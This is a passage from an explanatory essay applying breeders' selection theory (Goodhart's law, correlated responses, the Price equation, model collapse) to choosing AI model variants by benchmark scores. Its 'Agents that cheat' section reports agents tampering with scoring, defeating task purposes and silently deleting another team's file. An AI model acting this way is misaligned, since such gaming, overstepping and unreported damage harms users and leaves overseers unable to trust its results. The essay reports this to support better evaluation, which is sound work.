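| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Target stops rising, somewhat below its maximum |
| Normal | Normal | Target keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Target rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | Proxy and target become almost perfectly correlated among the top candidates |
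| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | Proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top candidates |

The reason is how far candidates overshoot a cutoff, *m*. A candidate with target value *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g* to pass, so a worse candidate needs a larger error. With normal errors, candidates that need larger errors overshoot less on average, so those with the highest proxy values still tend to be better. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for all candidates, so once the cutoff exceeds the target's maximum, the proxy doesn't help identify the better ones. With power-law errors of exponent *β*, the average overshoot is (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2), which is largest for the worst candidates.

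El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and target vanishes among the top candidates, and strong when it becomes negative. By this definition, even normally distributed errors produce a weak Goodhart's law, although the target keeps rising. The top candidates' scores become too similar to distinguish them well, so the correlation falls toward zero, though extremely slowly.

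The strong form can occur even when the overall correlation is high. In one example, with a uniform target and power-law errors, the correlation across all candidates is above 0.99, yet very strong selection still lowers the target. But the strong form may appear only when selection is extremely strict. In another example, where both target and error followed power laws, it appeared only once selection reached about one in four million.

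They suggest that selecting a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. The minimum share would be about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. This advice is far too strict for normally distributed errors. It would rule out selection altogether at any correlation below 0.71, yet breeders regularly make progress with less accurate measurements than that.

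Their sixth theorem drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the target. It gives an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but have the thickest tail where the target is worst. As selection becomes stronger, the expected target value falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two further cases without independence. In one, target and error are jointly normal, with any covariance *c* between them, and the target has the larger variance. For a high cutoff *m*, the expected target is then approximately:

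*m* × (*V*(*G*) + *c*) / (*V*(*G*) + *V*(*ξ*) + 2*c*)

The fraction is the slope of the regression of target on proxy, as in the breeders' response formula. The target therefore keeps rising while the correlation among the top candidates falls toward zero, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call a benign Goodhart's law. The condition on the variances is stricter than necessary. The opening example violates it when score and target are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but a positive correlation is enough for the target to rise.

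Their other result covers only one heavy-tailed example. The target follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mostly in candidates with low target values. Stronger selection then drives the selected candidate's target value toward zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. How errors depend on the target can therefore matter as much as how often extreme errors occur.

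### Finding out which case applies

Breeders' formulas normally assume the benign case, in which values follow a bell curve. This is plausible for yield, because it adds up many small effects from genes, soil and weather, and such sums tend toward a bell curve. Breeders also retest their selected lines, so a mislabelled plot or a weighing error seldom determines which variety farmers get.

Sampling noise on a benchmark with many questions is also close to normal. The greater danger is a large error that persists across tests, such as a grading fault or leaked questions. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so the theorems about unbounded proxies do not apply exactly, but the grading example shows that a bounded score can also mislead.

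*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed proxies, choosing the best of *n* answers avoids the most severe failures that can occur when developers train a model on the proxy. It shows that the expected proxy value of the chosen answer grows no faster than a power of log *n*. This limit does not guarantee that the chosen answer is better.

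The distribution of proxy scores alone is not enough to tell which case applies, because a thick upper tail may come from excellent candidates or from large errors. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of that tail to decide how far to trust the highest-scoring answers, which avoids the work of measuring the target. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead compares proxy rank with true usefulness within a fixed pool of answers. This requires measuring the target, but it can show whether usefulness declines among the top ranks.

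A developer could do the same with 1,000 variants by measuring the target on a random sample and on the ten with the highest scores. A regression line fitted to the random sample would then give a forecast for the top ten. With the figures from the opening example, the top ten should average 1.19 standard deviations above the mean on the target, with a standard error of about 0.28. An average near zero would be strong evidence against the normal model, but a shortfall of a quarter could be chance. The developer should also examine the highest-scoring variants individually, because a single faulty variant hardly changes the average of ten. A random sample of 100 variants would miss a one-in-a-thousand fault about 90% of the time.

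If the ten highest-scoring variants keep their lead on fresh benchmark questions but do poorly on the target, the cause is a lasting error, not luck.

Hu and Tang's rewrites show that a thick tail is not always dangerous in this way. Most of the extreme rewrites did great harm and scored badly, so selection rejected them. The breeder's equation overestimated the improvement, but the best-scoring rewrites were still better than their batch's average. However, with only four rewrites per batch, selection was far too weak to test what happens at the extreme.

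## Correlations between benchmark scores across public models

Benchmark scores are correlated across public models, but much of that correlation comes from differences that don't exist among variants of one model. If a developer has no data on the target and looks for a proxy in public leaderboards, these correlations don't establish that a single inexpensive benchmark is good enough for choosing among the developer's own variants.

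### How strongly scores move together

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) assembles three tables of public results, each with a row per model and a column per test. The first covers 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam benchmark. The second covers 56 tasks for 263 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The third pools nine leaderboards and covers 118 models on 114 benchmarks, though 69% of its cells are empty.

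All three tables are nearly low-rank, which means that a few numbers per model, called strengths here, reproduce most of the variation in the scores but not all of it. In the simplest case, every model would have a single overall strength, and every test would have an average score and a sensitivity to that strength. One number per model and two per subject would then be enough to rebuild the whole MMLU table, or about 5,600 numbers instead of 310,000. Apart from the averages, such a table has rank one. To reproduce 90% of the variation, Smola needed 2 strengths per model for the MMLU table, 6 for the embedding models and 8 for the pooled leaderboards. These strengths are principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much variation as possible. They need not match any ability that a person would recognize.

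Smola then estimated the correlations from nine-tenths of the models and used a few benchmarks to predict the other scores of the remaining tenth. One well-chosen MMLU subject explained 86% of the variance in the other subjects, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.93. Five well-chosen subjects explained 92%, and five random ones 89%. On the pooled leaderboards, which have more varied tests, one well-chosen benchmark explained about half of the variance and five explained 61%.

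A benchmark can be a poor predictor of other benchmarks even when they jointly predict it well. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks in the pooled table jointly account for 95% of the variance in the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. That score alone explained only 17% of the variance in the others. Smola therefore recommends choosing benchmarks so that each one left out is highly correlated with at least one that is chosen.

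The correlations can also be badly wrong when many scores are missing. The BenchPress table covers 83 models on 49 benchmarks, with scores taken from papers and developers' documents, and two-thirds of its cells are empty. The correlations estimated from it implied that five benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others, but those five explained none of the variance for models that weren't used in the estimation. Developers also choose which results to publish, so the missing scores are unlikely to be a random sample.

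Even a table of well-estimated correlations covers only the tests in it. When Smola chose benchmarks for embedding models while ignoring one type of task, the chosen benchmarks predicted scores on that type no better than random benchmarks did. None of these tables includes a measure of how useful a model is to a particular company's customers.

### The correlation among variants of one model

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports conclusions beyond its own test only with additional assumptions, which need their own evidence. A developer who applies a correlation found across public models to variants of one model assumes that the variants differ from each other in the same way public models do. This is doubtful because public models differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Variants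 of one model usually have the same size and differ in their fine-tuning, which can improve one skill while making another worse.

In an invented example, three base models of different sizes each have three fine-tuned variants. The table gives each variant's benchmark score and the share of users' tasks it completes.

| Variant | Benchmark score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 28 | 37% |
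| Small B | 30 | 35% |
| Small C | 32 | 33% |
| Medium A | 48 | 50% |
| Medium B | 50 | 52% |
| Medium C | 52 | 48% |
| Large A | 68 | 67% |
| Large B | 70 | 63% |
| Large C | 72 | 65% |

Across all nine variants, the correlation is 0.98. Subtracting each base model's averages from its variants' figures changes it to −0.67. A customer who can choose any of the nine does well to pick the highest scorer, Large C, which completes 65% of tasks compared with an average of 50%. But if a developer has only the medium variants, picking the highest scorer gets them the worst of the three.

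The overall correlation combines the two kinds of difference in the same way that a measured correlation combines genetic and environmental ones:

*r*all = *r*between × √(*B*X × *B*Y) + *r*within × √((1 − *B*X) × (1 − *B*Y))

Here *B* is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from differences between base models. In the example it is 99% for the benchmark and 98% for tasks completed, so the variants hardly affect the overall correlation. If the correlation within base models were +0.67 instead of −0.67, the overall correlation would rise only from 0.98 to 0.995. A high correlation on a leaderboard is therefore compatible with almost any correlation among variants of the same base model.

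The correlation can also shrink without any trade-off between skills. Suppose one straight line relates benchmark and target for all models, with equal scatter around it everywhere and an overall correlation of 0.95. Among candidates whose benchmark scores have a tenth of the full spread, the correlation falls to 0.29. The line has the same slope, but the scatter is now large compared with the differences between candidates.

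Measurement noise further weakens the correlation among variants. If a test's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, its reliability is above 0.99 among public models whose lasting differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.69 among variants whose lasting differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two tests with a reliability of 0.69 and a true correlation of 0.6 would show a measured correlation of about 0.42. A developer who finds a weak correlation among variants should therefore check the tests' reliabilities before rejecting the benchmark.

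Breeders also distinguish correlations between families from correlations within them. In a randomly mating population, half the variance in breeding values lies between families of full siblings and half within them. The same genes cause both halves, so the genetic correlation between two traits should be the same between families as within them. This does not hold when the families come from populations with different histories. Such differences also explain why yield and the anthesis-silking interval correlated so strongly across cycles of maize selection. Base models from different companies are more like separate populations than families from one randomly mating population, because each has its own size, data and training history.

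A developer can estimate the correlation within base models by subtracting each base model's average from its variants' scores, as in the example. A precise estimate requires many variants. With three variants from each of ten base models, the standard error is about 0.22 if the true correlation is zero. The result is also an average over the ten base models, and fine-tuning for code may create a different trade-off from fine-tuning for conversation.

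### Related models score alike

Many public models are modified copies of others, and their developers do not always disclose the ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to reconstruct it. They gave each model the beginnings of lines from mathematical texts or computer code and recorded how it continued them. Each beginning plays the role of a gene, and the possible continuations are its variants, or alleles. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the frequencies with which two models produce a given continuation, the similarity of the models is:

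similarity = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

The sums run over all beginnings and continuations. A similarity of 1 means each continuation is as frequent in one model as in the other, and 0 means the two models never produce the same continuation. Yax and colleagues found that 128 beginnings with 32 samples each balanced precision and cost well.

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The resulting family trees mostly agreed with known relationships, and the branching was correct for five models descended from Mistral. Similarity between models' outputs also predicted their benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, the researchers tested each prediction on a family left out of the fitting. These predictions succeeded, which suggests that models with similar outputs also have similar scores, even when they are not closely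 related.

Models that share ancestry provide less information about the correlation between two benchmarks than the same number of independent models would. Suppose a leaderboard lists 1,000 models, all near-copies of ten base models, and two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6. Treating the models as independent gives a standard error of 0.02, but with effectively ten models, the standard error is about 0.21.

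It also makes predictions look better than they are for an unfamiliar model, because a random tenth of the models usually has relatives among the other nine-tenths. Smola repeated the predictions, leaving whole families out of the estimation. The table shows the share of variance that five selected benchmarks explained.

| Table of scores | Random models left out | Whole family left out |
|---|---|---|
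| MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Embedding tasks | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| HELM Lite, a set of ten varied tests | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Prediction got worse on 8 of the 11 tables Smola tested. The two columns use slightly different averages, so small differences mean little. The true drop for MMLU is probably larger than the one reported, because Smola identified families from model names, and descendants that couldn't be identified by name stayed in the estimation data.

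Even the right-hand column does not give the correlation that a developer needs, because a family such as Llama contains models of several sizes. A test on later models comes closer to removing such broad differences. Smola used 119 models from before January 2025 in Epoch AI's data to predict the scores of 158 later ones. Five benchmarks explained 64% of the variance around the older models' average (R² = 0.64), but most of that was the general improvement in newer models, which does not help a developer choose among them. Measured around the newer models' own average, R² was −0.96, meaning the squared errors were about twice as large as those from predicting that average for every newer model.

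Some of this error may come from predictions that are too high or too low by the same amount for all the newer models, which would not change their ranking. The results were better in two other tables, where five benchmarks still explained 37% of the variance around the newer models' own averages in HELM Lite and 52% in the embedding tasks.

### What remains after controlling for size

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks still agree after controlling for model size. Developers often evaluate models in smaller languages with machine translations of MMLU. The study compared 29 models' scores on such translations with their scores on tests originally written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian.

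They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, decision accuracy is (1 + *τ*)/2, so a *τ* of 0.89 means the translated test orders about 94% of pairs correctly.

For each native test, they then fitted two regressions. The first predicted the native score from the logarithm of the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language, and the second added the translated MMLU score as a predictor. The table shows the additional share of variance that the translated score explained.

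| Native test | Kendall's *τ* | Added share of variance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Other Estonian exams | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
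| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | Not significant |

"Robust" means, among other things, that the effect stayed significant when Thellmann and colleagues removed any one of 17 model families. For the Danish citizenship test, removing just the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models made the effect non-significant.

A test with a high rank correlation may still add little information. In the Danish result, the translated test orders about 91% of model pairs correctly, but a developer who already knows each model's size and reading score learns almost nothing more from it. A small added share of explained variance can also understate how much a test adds. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading already explained 95.4% of the variance, so the additional 2.4% is about half of what was left, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 after controlling for size and reading.

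Size and reading skill are incomplete measures of general ability, since newer models often do better than older ones of the same size. Thellmann and colleagues therefore added each model's score on the English MMLU as a further control. The translated score still contributed significantly for six of the seven tests, all except the one on facts about Sweden. That test covers mostly local knowledge and is also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so either difference could explain the exception.

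These correlations are closer to what a selector needs than the raw ones, and most of them remained. But the 29 models come from 17 families and include few variants of any one base model, so they cannot show how well a translated test would rank such variants.

### Training on the test task

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a type of test. A developer may legitimately include question-and-answer material in pretraining, or choose training data that raise benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practices "training on the test task" and distinguish them from training on leaked test questions.

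They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by fitting this equation:

accuracy = chance level + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

*C* is pretraining compute. Accuracy stays at chance until log *C* reaches *c*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

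Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. As a check, the team gave this training to copies of older models, which then had an advantage over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The advantage disappeared when the team trained both the copies and the originals further on the same material.

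Another experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came more from skill with multiple-choice questions than from memorized answers. The newer models had no apparent advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, under the usual scoring, which does not ask the model to pick a lettered option. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format.

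Preparing models for particular benchmarks can add to the error that two multiple-choice benchmarks share because of their answer format. It can also weaken the agreement between benchmarks with different formats when developers prepare some models for one and some for the other.

### Equal preparation before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended this adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's training questions, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

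Without fine-tuning, the average *τ* between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that they ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84. A single principal component explained 86% of the variation with fine-tuning, up from 70% without it.

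Unequal preparation plausibly explains much of the original disagreement, but some of the improvement may have come from less noisy scores. A model that can't follow a question format scores near chance, and fine-tuning raises its score enough to be informative. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues excluded six with odd fine-tuning results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

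After fine-tuning, the main component rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. It explained 93% of the variation among the 26 Qwen models, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This shows that equally prepared models of different sizes rank consistently across benchmarks, but equally prepared variants of the same size might not, because most of the variation the component captures may be missing among them.

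Equal preparation also made a secondary trait that takes little compute to measure more useful. This trait is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The perplexity and benchmark rankings had an average *τ* of 0.48 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. Perplexity measured before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after it more closely for base models (*τ* = 0.78) than for models that their developers had trained to follow instructions (*τ* = 0.51). Instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores but worsen the prediction of ordinary text, so how useful this proxy is depends on which kinds of model are being compared.

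Breeders similarly grow all their lines in one trial so that no line benefits from a better field. They can also multiply every line's seed on the same farm first, since well-grown seed may give a line a strong start unrelated to its genes. Equal fine-tuning also removes the advantage of a better start, but unlike a field trial, it changes the candidates, because a fine-tuned model has different weights from the released model.

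Fine-tuning models before comparing them can hide differences that matter to anyone who will use a model as released. Suppose model A scores 60 as released and 78 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 70 and 74. A company that plans to fine-tune on its own tasks should start with A, and one that doesn't should use B. Comparing only the fine-tuned scores would hide the advantage of B's preparation, which the second company would benefit from. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains the way to judge whether a model is ready to use. Some commercial providers also make fine-tuning difficult, so their customers can only test the models directly.

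### Agents that cheat

Capability benchmarks give little or no weight to some traits that matter to users, such as how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete its tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes what counts as cheating, such as tampering with the scoring or achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

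Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the pattern that related models behave alike. But knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing the model, because rates can vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so these three Google models span most of the range.

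Twenty models from a few developers are too few, and too closely related, to establish how cheating correlates with capability. Small differences in cheating rates, such as the one between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also mean little, because a few runs in one scenario could account for them.

A capability score can count cheating as success. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a security benchmark and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Suppose one variant never cheats and passes 40% of tasks, while another solves 30% honestly and passes a further 15% by cheating. A developer who looks only at the pass rate will choose the second, which scores 45%.

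## Inheritance, training and repeated selection

Offspring may keep only part of their parents' advantage, so a breeder who selects parents has to wait to see how the offspring perform. A developer who builds the next version of a model from the one selected in the last round is also uncertain how much of its advantage will carry over.

### Selection and transmission

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average into the effect of selection and the effect of transmission. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes it as:

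Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a candidate's value for some trait, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average value from one generation to the next. A candidate's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of descendants divided by the average number. The selection term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when candidates with high values leave more descendants. Δ*z* is the average value of a candidate's descendants minus the candidate's own value. The transmission term, E(*w* × Δ*z*), averages this difference over all candidates, weighting each by its relative fitness.

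Suppose four checkpoints complete 40, 45, 50 and 55% of users' tasks, an average of 47.5%. The second and fourth score highest on a benchmark, so the developer trains two new models from each. These two parents average 50%, so selection contributes +2.5 points. Suppose the new models from the weaker parent average 47% and those from the stronger one average 51%. They differ from their parents by +2 and −4 points, so transmission contributes −1 point on average. The overall average therefore rises by only 1.5 points, to 49%.

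The split between selection and transmission depends on which value one tracks. If the selected plants exceed the average by 10 units in a trait with a heritability of 0.3, selection contributes +10 to the change in measured values and transmission contributes −7, because the offspring do not inherit the good soil that helped their parents. Selection contributes +3 to the change in breeding values, and transmission contributes nothing on average if the effects of genes simply add up. Breeders work with breeding values for this reason. A correlated response is then the covariance between relative fitness and the breeding value of the target trait.

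AI developers have no established equivalent of a breeding value, so they can't assume that the transmission term is zero, and the Price equation does not help them predict it. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that the equation is true by definition and holds even if descendants do not resemble their ancestors at all. Critics, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, dismiss it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one mathematically, but thinks that separating selection from everything else makes many problems easier to analyze. He also accepts that the equation cannot follow a population through several rounds without further assumptions about fitness and inheritance.

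### What sex adds in crops

A plant passes on a random half of its genes to each offspring, so an offspring's expected breeding value is the average of its parents'. A maize breeder who selects the best ears but lets pollen from the whole field fertilize them therefore gets half the response that selecting both parents equally strongly would give.

Sexual reproduction also creates new combinations of genes. When a plant forms pollen or egg cells, its paired chromosomes exchange segments in a process called recombination. If one line has the better versions of some genes and another line has the better versions of others, some descendants of a cross can surpass both. In one experiment, researchers selected two lines of mice for large nests until neither line improved further. After they crossed the lines, selection began to increase nest size again.

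Recombination also affects genetic correlations, which have two main causes. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which versions of different genes occur together more or less often than chance would predict. This can happen because the population recently arose from a mixture of lines, and it lasts longest between genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Under random mating, the share of the association that remains after *t* generations is:

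remaining share = (1 − *c*)^*t*

Here *c* is the chance that recombination separates the two genes in one generation. After ten generations, 90% of the association is left if *c* is 1%, and 35% if *c* is 10%. For genes on different chromosomes, *c* is 50% and only 0.1% is left. The decay is slower in self-fertilizing crops such as wheat, because recombination has no effect where the two copies of a chromosome are identical.

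A correlation due to pleiotropy does not decay in this way. If a gene raises canopy cover and the extra leaves feed the grain, cover will still predict yield after many crosses, but if the genes for cover and yield merely came from the same ancestor, the correlation can fade within a few breeding cycles. The distinction also matters for unwanted correlations, such as the one between high yield and low protein in wheat. A breeder can break a correlation that comes from linkage by growing enough offspring to find the rare recombinants, but breaking one that comes from pleiotropy requires different genes.

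Fine-tuning from a single checkpoint includes no such reshuffling, so an accidental association between two skills stays until further training changes it.

### Why predictions go out of date

Selection changes the variances and correlations that breeders use to predict its results. The quickest of these changes is the Bulmer effect. Selected plants resemble each other in the selected trait, so their breeding values vary less. A plant that was selected without the good version of one gene usually has good versions of others. Good versions of different genes therefore become negatively associated, and this association, a form of linkage disequilibrium, reduces the variance of the next generation.

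In the earlier example, heritability was 0.6 for the secondary trait and 0.2 for the target, and the genetic correlation between them was 0.6. The table shows what happens when the breeder keeps the top 5% on the secondary trait, assuming that both traits follow bell curves and are shaped by many genes of small effect. The variances are relative to those among all candidates.

| | All candidates | Selected parents | Their offspring |
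|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of breeding values, secondary trait | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variance of breeding values, target | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Genetic correlation | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The offspring vary more than the selected parents because siblings inherit different halves of their parents' genes. Even so, a second round of equally strong selection would improve the target by 19% less than the first. If the breeder stopped selecting, recombination would break up the negative associations and most of the lost variance would return. The middle column describes the situation of a developer who continues from a shortlist of checkpoints, except that training may add new differences.

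Selection also causes a slower, permanent change. As it makes the better version of a gene more common, that gene contributes less to the differences between plants. Its contribution to the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the frequency of the better version, so it falls by 64% as the frequency rises from 50% to 90%. This can also change the correlation between traits. If a breeder selects for both yield and protein, gene versions that raise both spread fastest, until every plant has them. The remaining variation comes increasingly from versions that raise one trait and lower the other, so the correlation becomes more negative. Such changes are one reason maize breeders have to keep re-estimating the correlation between flowering delay and yield.

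Selection also distorts the bell curve that the breeder's equation assumes. In *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) simulated a population whose breeding values had two peaks, as can happen after a cross between breeds. The measured values still looked roughly bell-shaped, but the ratio of the response to the strength of selection, which should equal the heritability, varied with the selection cutoff.

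Houchmandzadeh derives an alternative for cases in which the breeder prefers an intermediate value, such as a certain height, and the chance of keeping a plant follows a bell curve around it:

*R*′ = *S*′ × (*σ*²W + *σ*²E) / *σ*²W

Here *S*′ is how far the selected parents' average lies from the preferred value, and *R*′ is how far the offspring's average lies from it. *σ*W is the width of the breeder's preference, and *σ*E is the standard deviation of environmental effects. If *σ*W and *σ*E are equal and the selected parents average 5 cm too short, their offspring will average 10 cm too short. The multiplier does not depend on genetic variance, so it stays the same from round to round, but the breeder still has to measure the selected parents each time. The formula does not apply when the breeder keeps the top 5%.

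### Correlated responses without sex

Houchmandzadeh shows that if genes have additive effects, the response to one round of selection is the same with or without sex. Sex matters more afterwards, because without recombination, favorable mutations that arise in different lineages cannot come together in one descendant.

Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, studied correlated responses in small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. The programs compete for processor time, which they gain by performing logic functions that the experimenters reward and lose by performing functions that the experimenters punish. Two of these functions, OR and EQU, compare strings of zeros and ones. OR marks the positions where at least one string has a 1, and EQU marks the positions where the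 strings match. The ancestor performed each function once per lifetime. The table shows how often its descendants performed them after about 11,000 generations, with 100 populations in each regime.

| Regime | OR | EQU |
|---|---|---|
| Reward EQU | 21.1 on average | Increased |
| Reward EQU, punish OR | Lost in all populations | Increased about as much |
| Reward OR | 117.9 on average | Lost in all populations |
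| Reward OR, punish EQU | 146.1 on average | Lost in all populations |

Selection for EQU raised OR, but selection for OR eliminated EQU. To find out why, Ostrowski and colleagues disabled the ancestor's instructions one at a time. They found that EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, plus others. Selection for EQU therefore protected OR, while selection for OR allowed mutations to destroy the other instructions that EQU needed.

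A single genetic correlation cannot describe this asymmetry, because its sign is the same whichever trait the breeder selects. The formula for a correlated response covers one generation of selection on existing variation, whereas these populations accumulated mutations over thousands of generations, so the result does not contradict it. But the result suggests a risk for long AI lineages. If writing software depends on following instructions, selecting for software skills may preserve both abilities, but selecting only for instruction-following might not preserve software skills.

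Punishing a linked function did not always remove it. When the experimenters started with a different ancestor, rewarded EQU and punished AND, which marks the positions where both strings have a 1, only 47 of 100 populations lost AND. Surprisingly, these populations performed EQU 343 times on average, compared with 261 times where AND was neither rewarded nor punished. They were also fitter when the experimenters moved them to the regime that rewarded only EQU.

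The punishment seems to have let populations reach better programs. Ostrowski and colleagues could measure the effect of the mutations that removed AND in 46 populations. All of these changes were beneficial under punishment, but 32 would have been harmful without it. More than half of the losses involved two or more mutations at once. Such combinations are rare, which helps explain why many populations kept AND. A temporary loss in the selected trait can therefore lead to a larger gain later, and a breeder or developer who always keeps the current best would miss that gain.

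In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, Do O and Whitlock (2023) compared sexual and asexual populations. They simulated 1,000 individuals with four traits. Each trait had a best value that shifted every ten generations. In some runs the four best values moved together, and in others they moved independently. They ran each combination of environment and type of reproduction 500 times, for 5,000 generations each time.

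When the best values moved together, the traits evolved a positive genetic covariance, about 19 times as large as in the independent environment for asexual populations and 16 times for sexual ones. The exact ratios mean little because the covariance in the independent environment was close to zero, but the two kinds of population clearly responded similarly. To separate the causes, do O and Whitlock shuffled gene versions among individuals, which removes linkage disequilibrium and leaves pleiotropy. Most of the covariance came from pleiotropy in both kinds of population. Linkage disequilibrium made a smaller, negative contribution, as expected when selection favors different gene combinations with the same total effect.

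New mutations in the asexual populations also came to affect the traits together. Past selection can therefore change both the current correlation between traits and which traits will respond together in the future. In a further test, do O and Whitlock fixed the pattern of pleiotropy and exposed copies of the asexual populations to each type of environment. The populations generally did best in the type they had evolved in.

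### What AI lineages inherit

AI developers also build candidates from earlier candidates, but what passes from one round to the next varies widely.

| Lineage | What the next round inherits | Where new differences come from |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual crop | Half of each parent's genes | Recombination and mutation |
| Clonal crop | All of the parent's genes | Mutation |
| Image generator retrained on its own output | Images | Randomness in training and generation |
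| Merged models | A mixture of the parents' weights | Choice of parents and proportions |
| Self-modifying coding agent | The agent's program code | Edits to that code |

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, by Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), is the closest application of the breeders' equations to a lineage of AI models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text descriptions, on a set of real images. The fine-tuned model made one new picture for each description, and these pictures became the training set for the next round. Every round started from the original Stable Diffusion weights, so each model inherited only the pictures from the one before it.

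Images of cartoons, handwriting, butterflies and faces began to deteriorate by the third round and soon became very poor. Mixing in 90% real images slowed the decline, but the measured distance from the original images still doubled in six rounds. The most influential setting was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the description steers the picture. High guidance exaggerated fine detail, and low guidance made the pictures blurry.

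Yoon and colleagues treat fine detail as a quantitative trait under selection. They model high guidance as keeping the 5% of images with the most detail, and low guidance as keeping the 30% with the least. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average amount of detail eventually changes by a constant amount per round while the variance levels off. The predicted curves match the measured detail over six rounds. However, nobody can observe the 5% and 30% shares, so the match is better evidence that the model can describe the change than that it could have forecast it.

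This experiment involves no selection, because every image enters the next training set and every description produces one new image. If each image is the parent of the next one with the same description, all images have equal fitness, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from transmission. The model also assumes that all visible variation among the selected images becomes genetic variation in the next round. An image used for training can pass on any accidental feature it contains, whereas plants do not pass on the effects of good soil.

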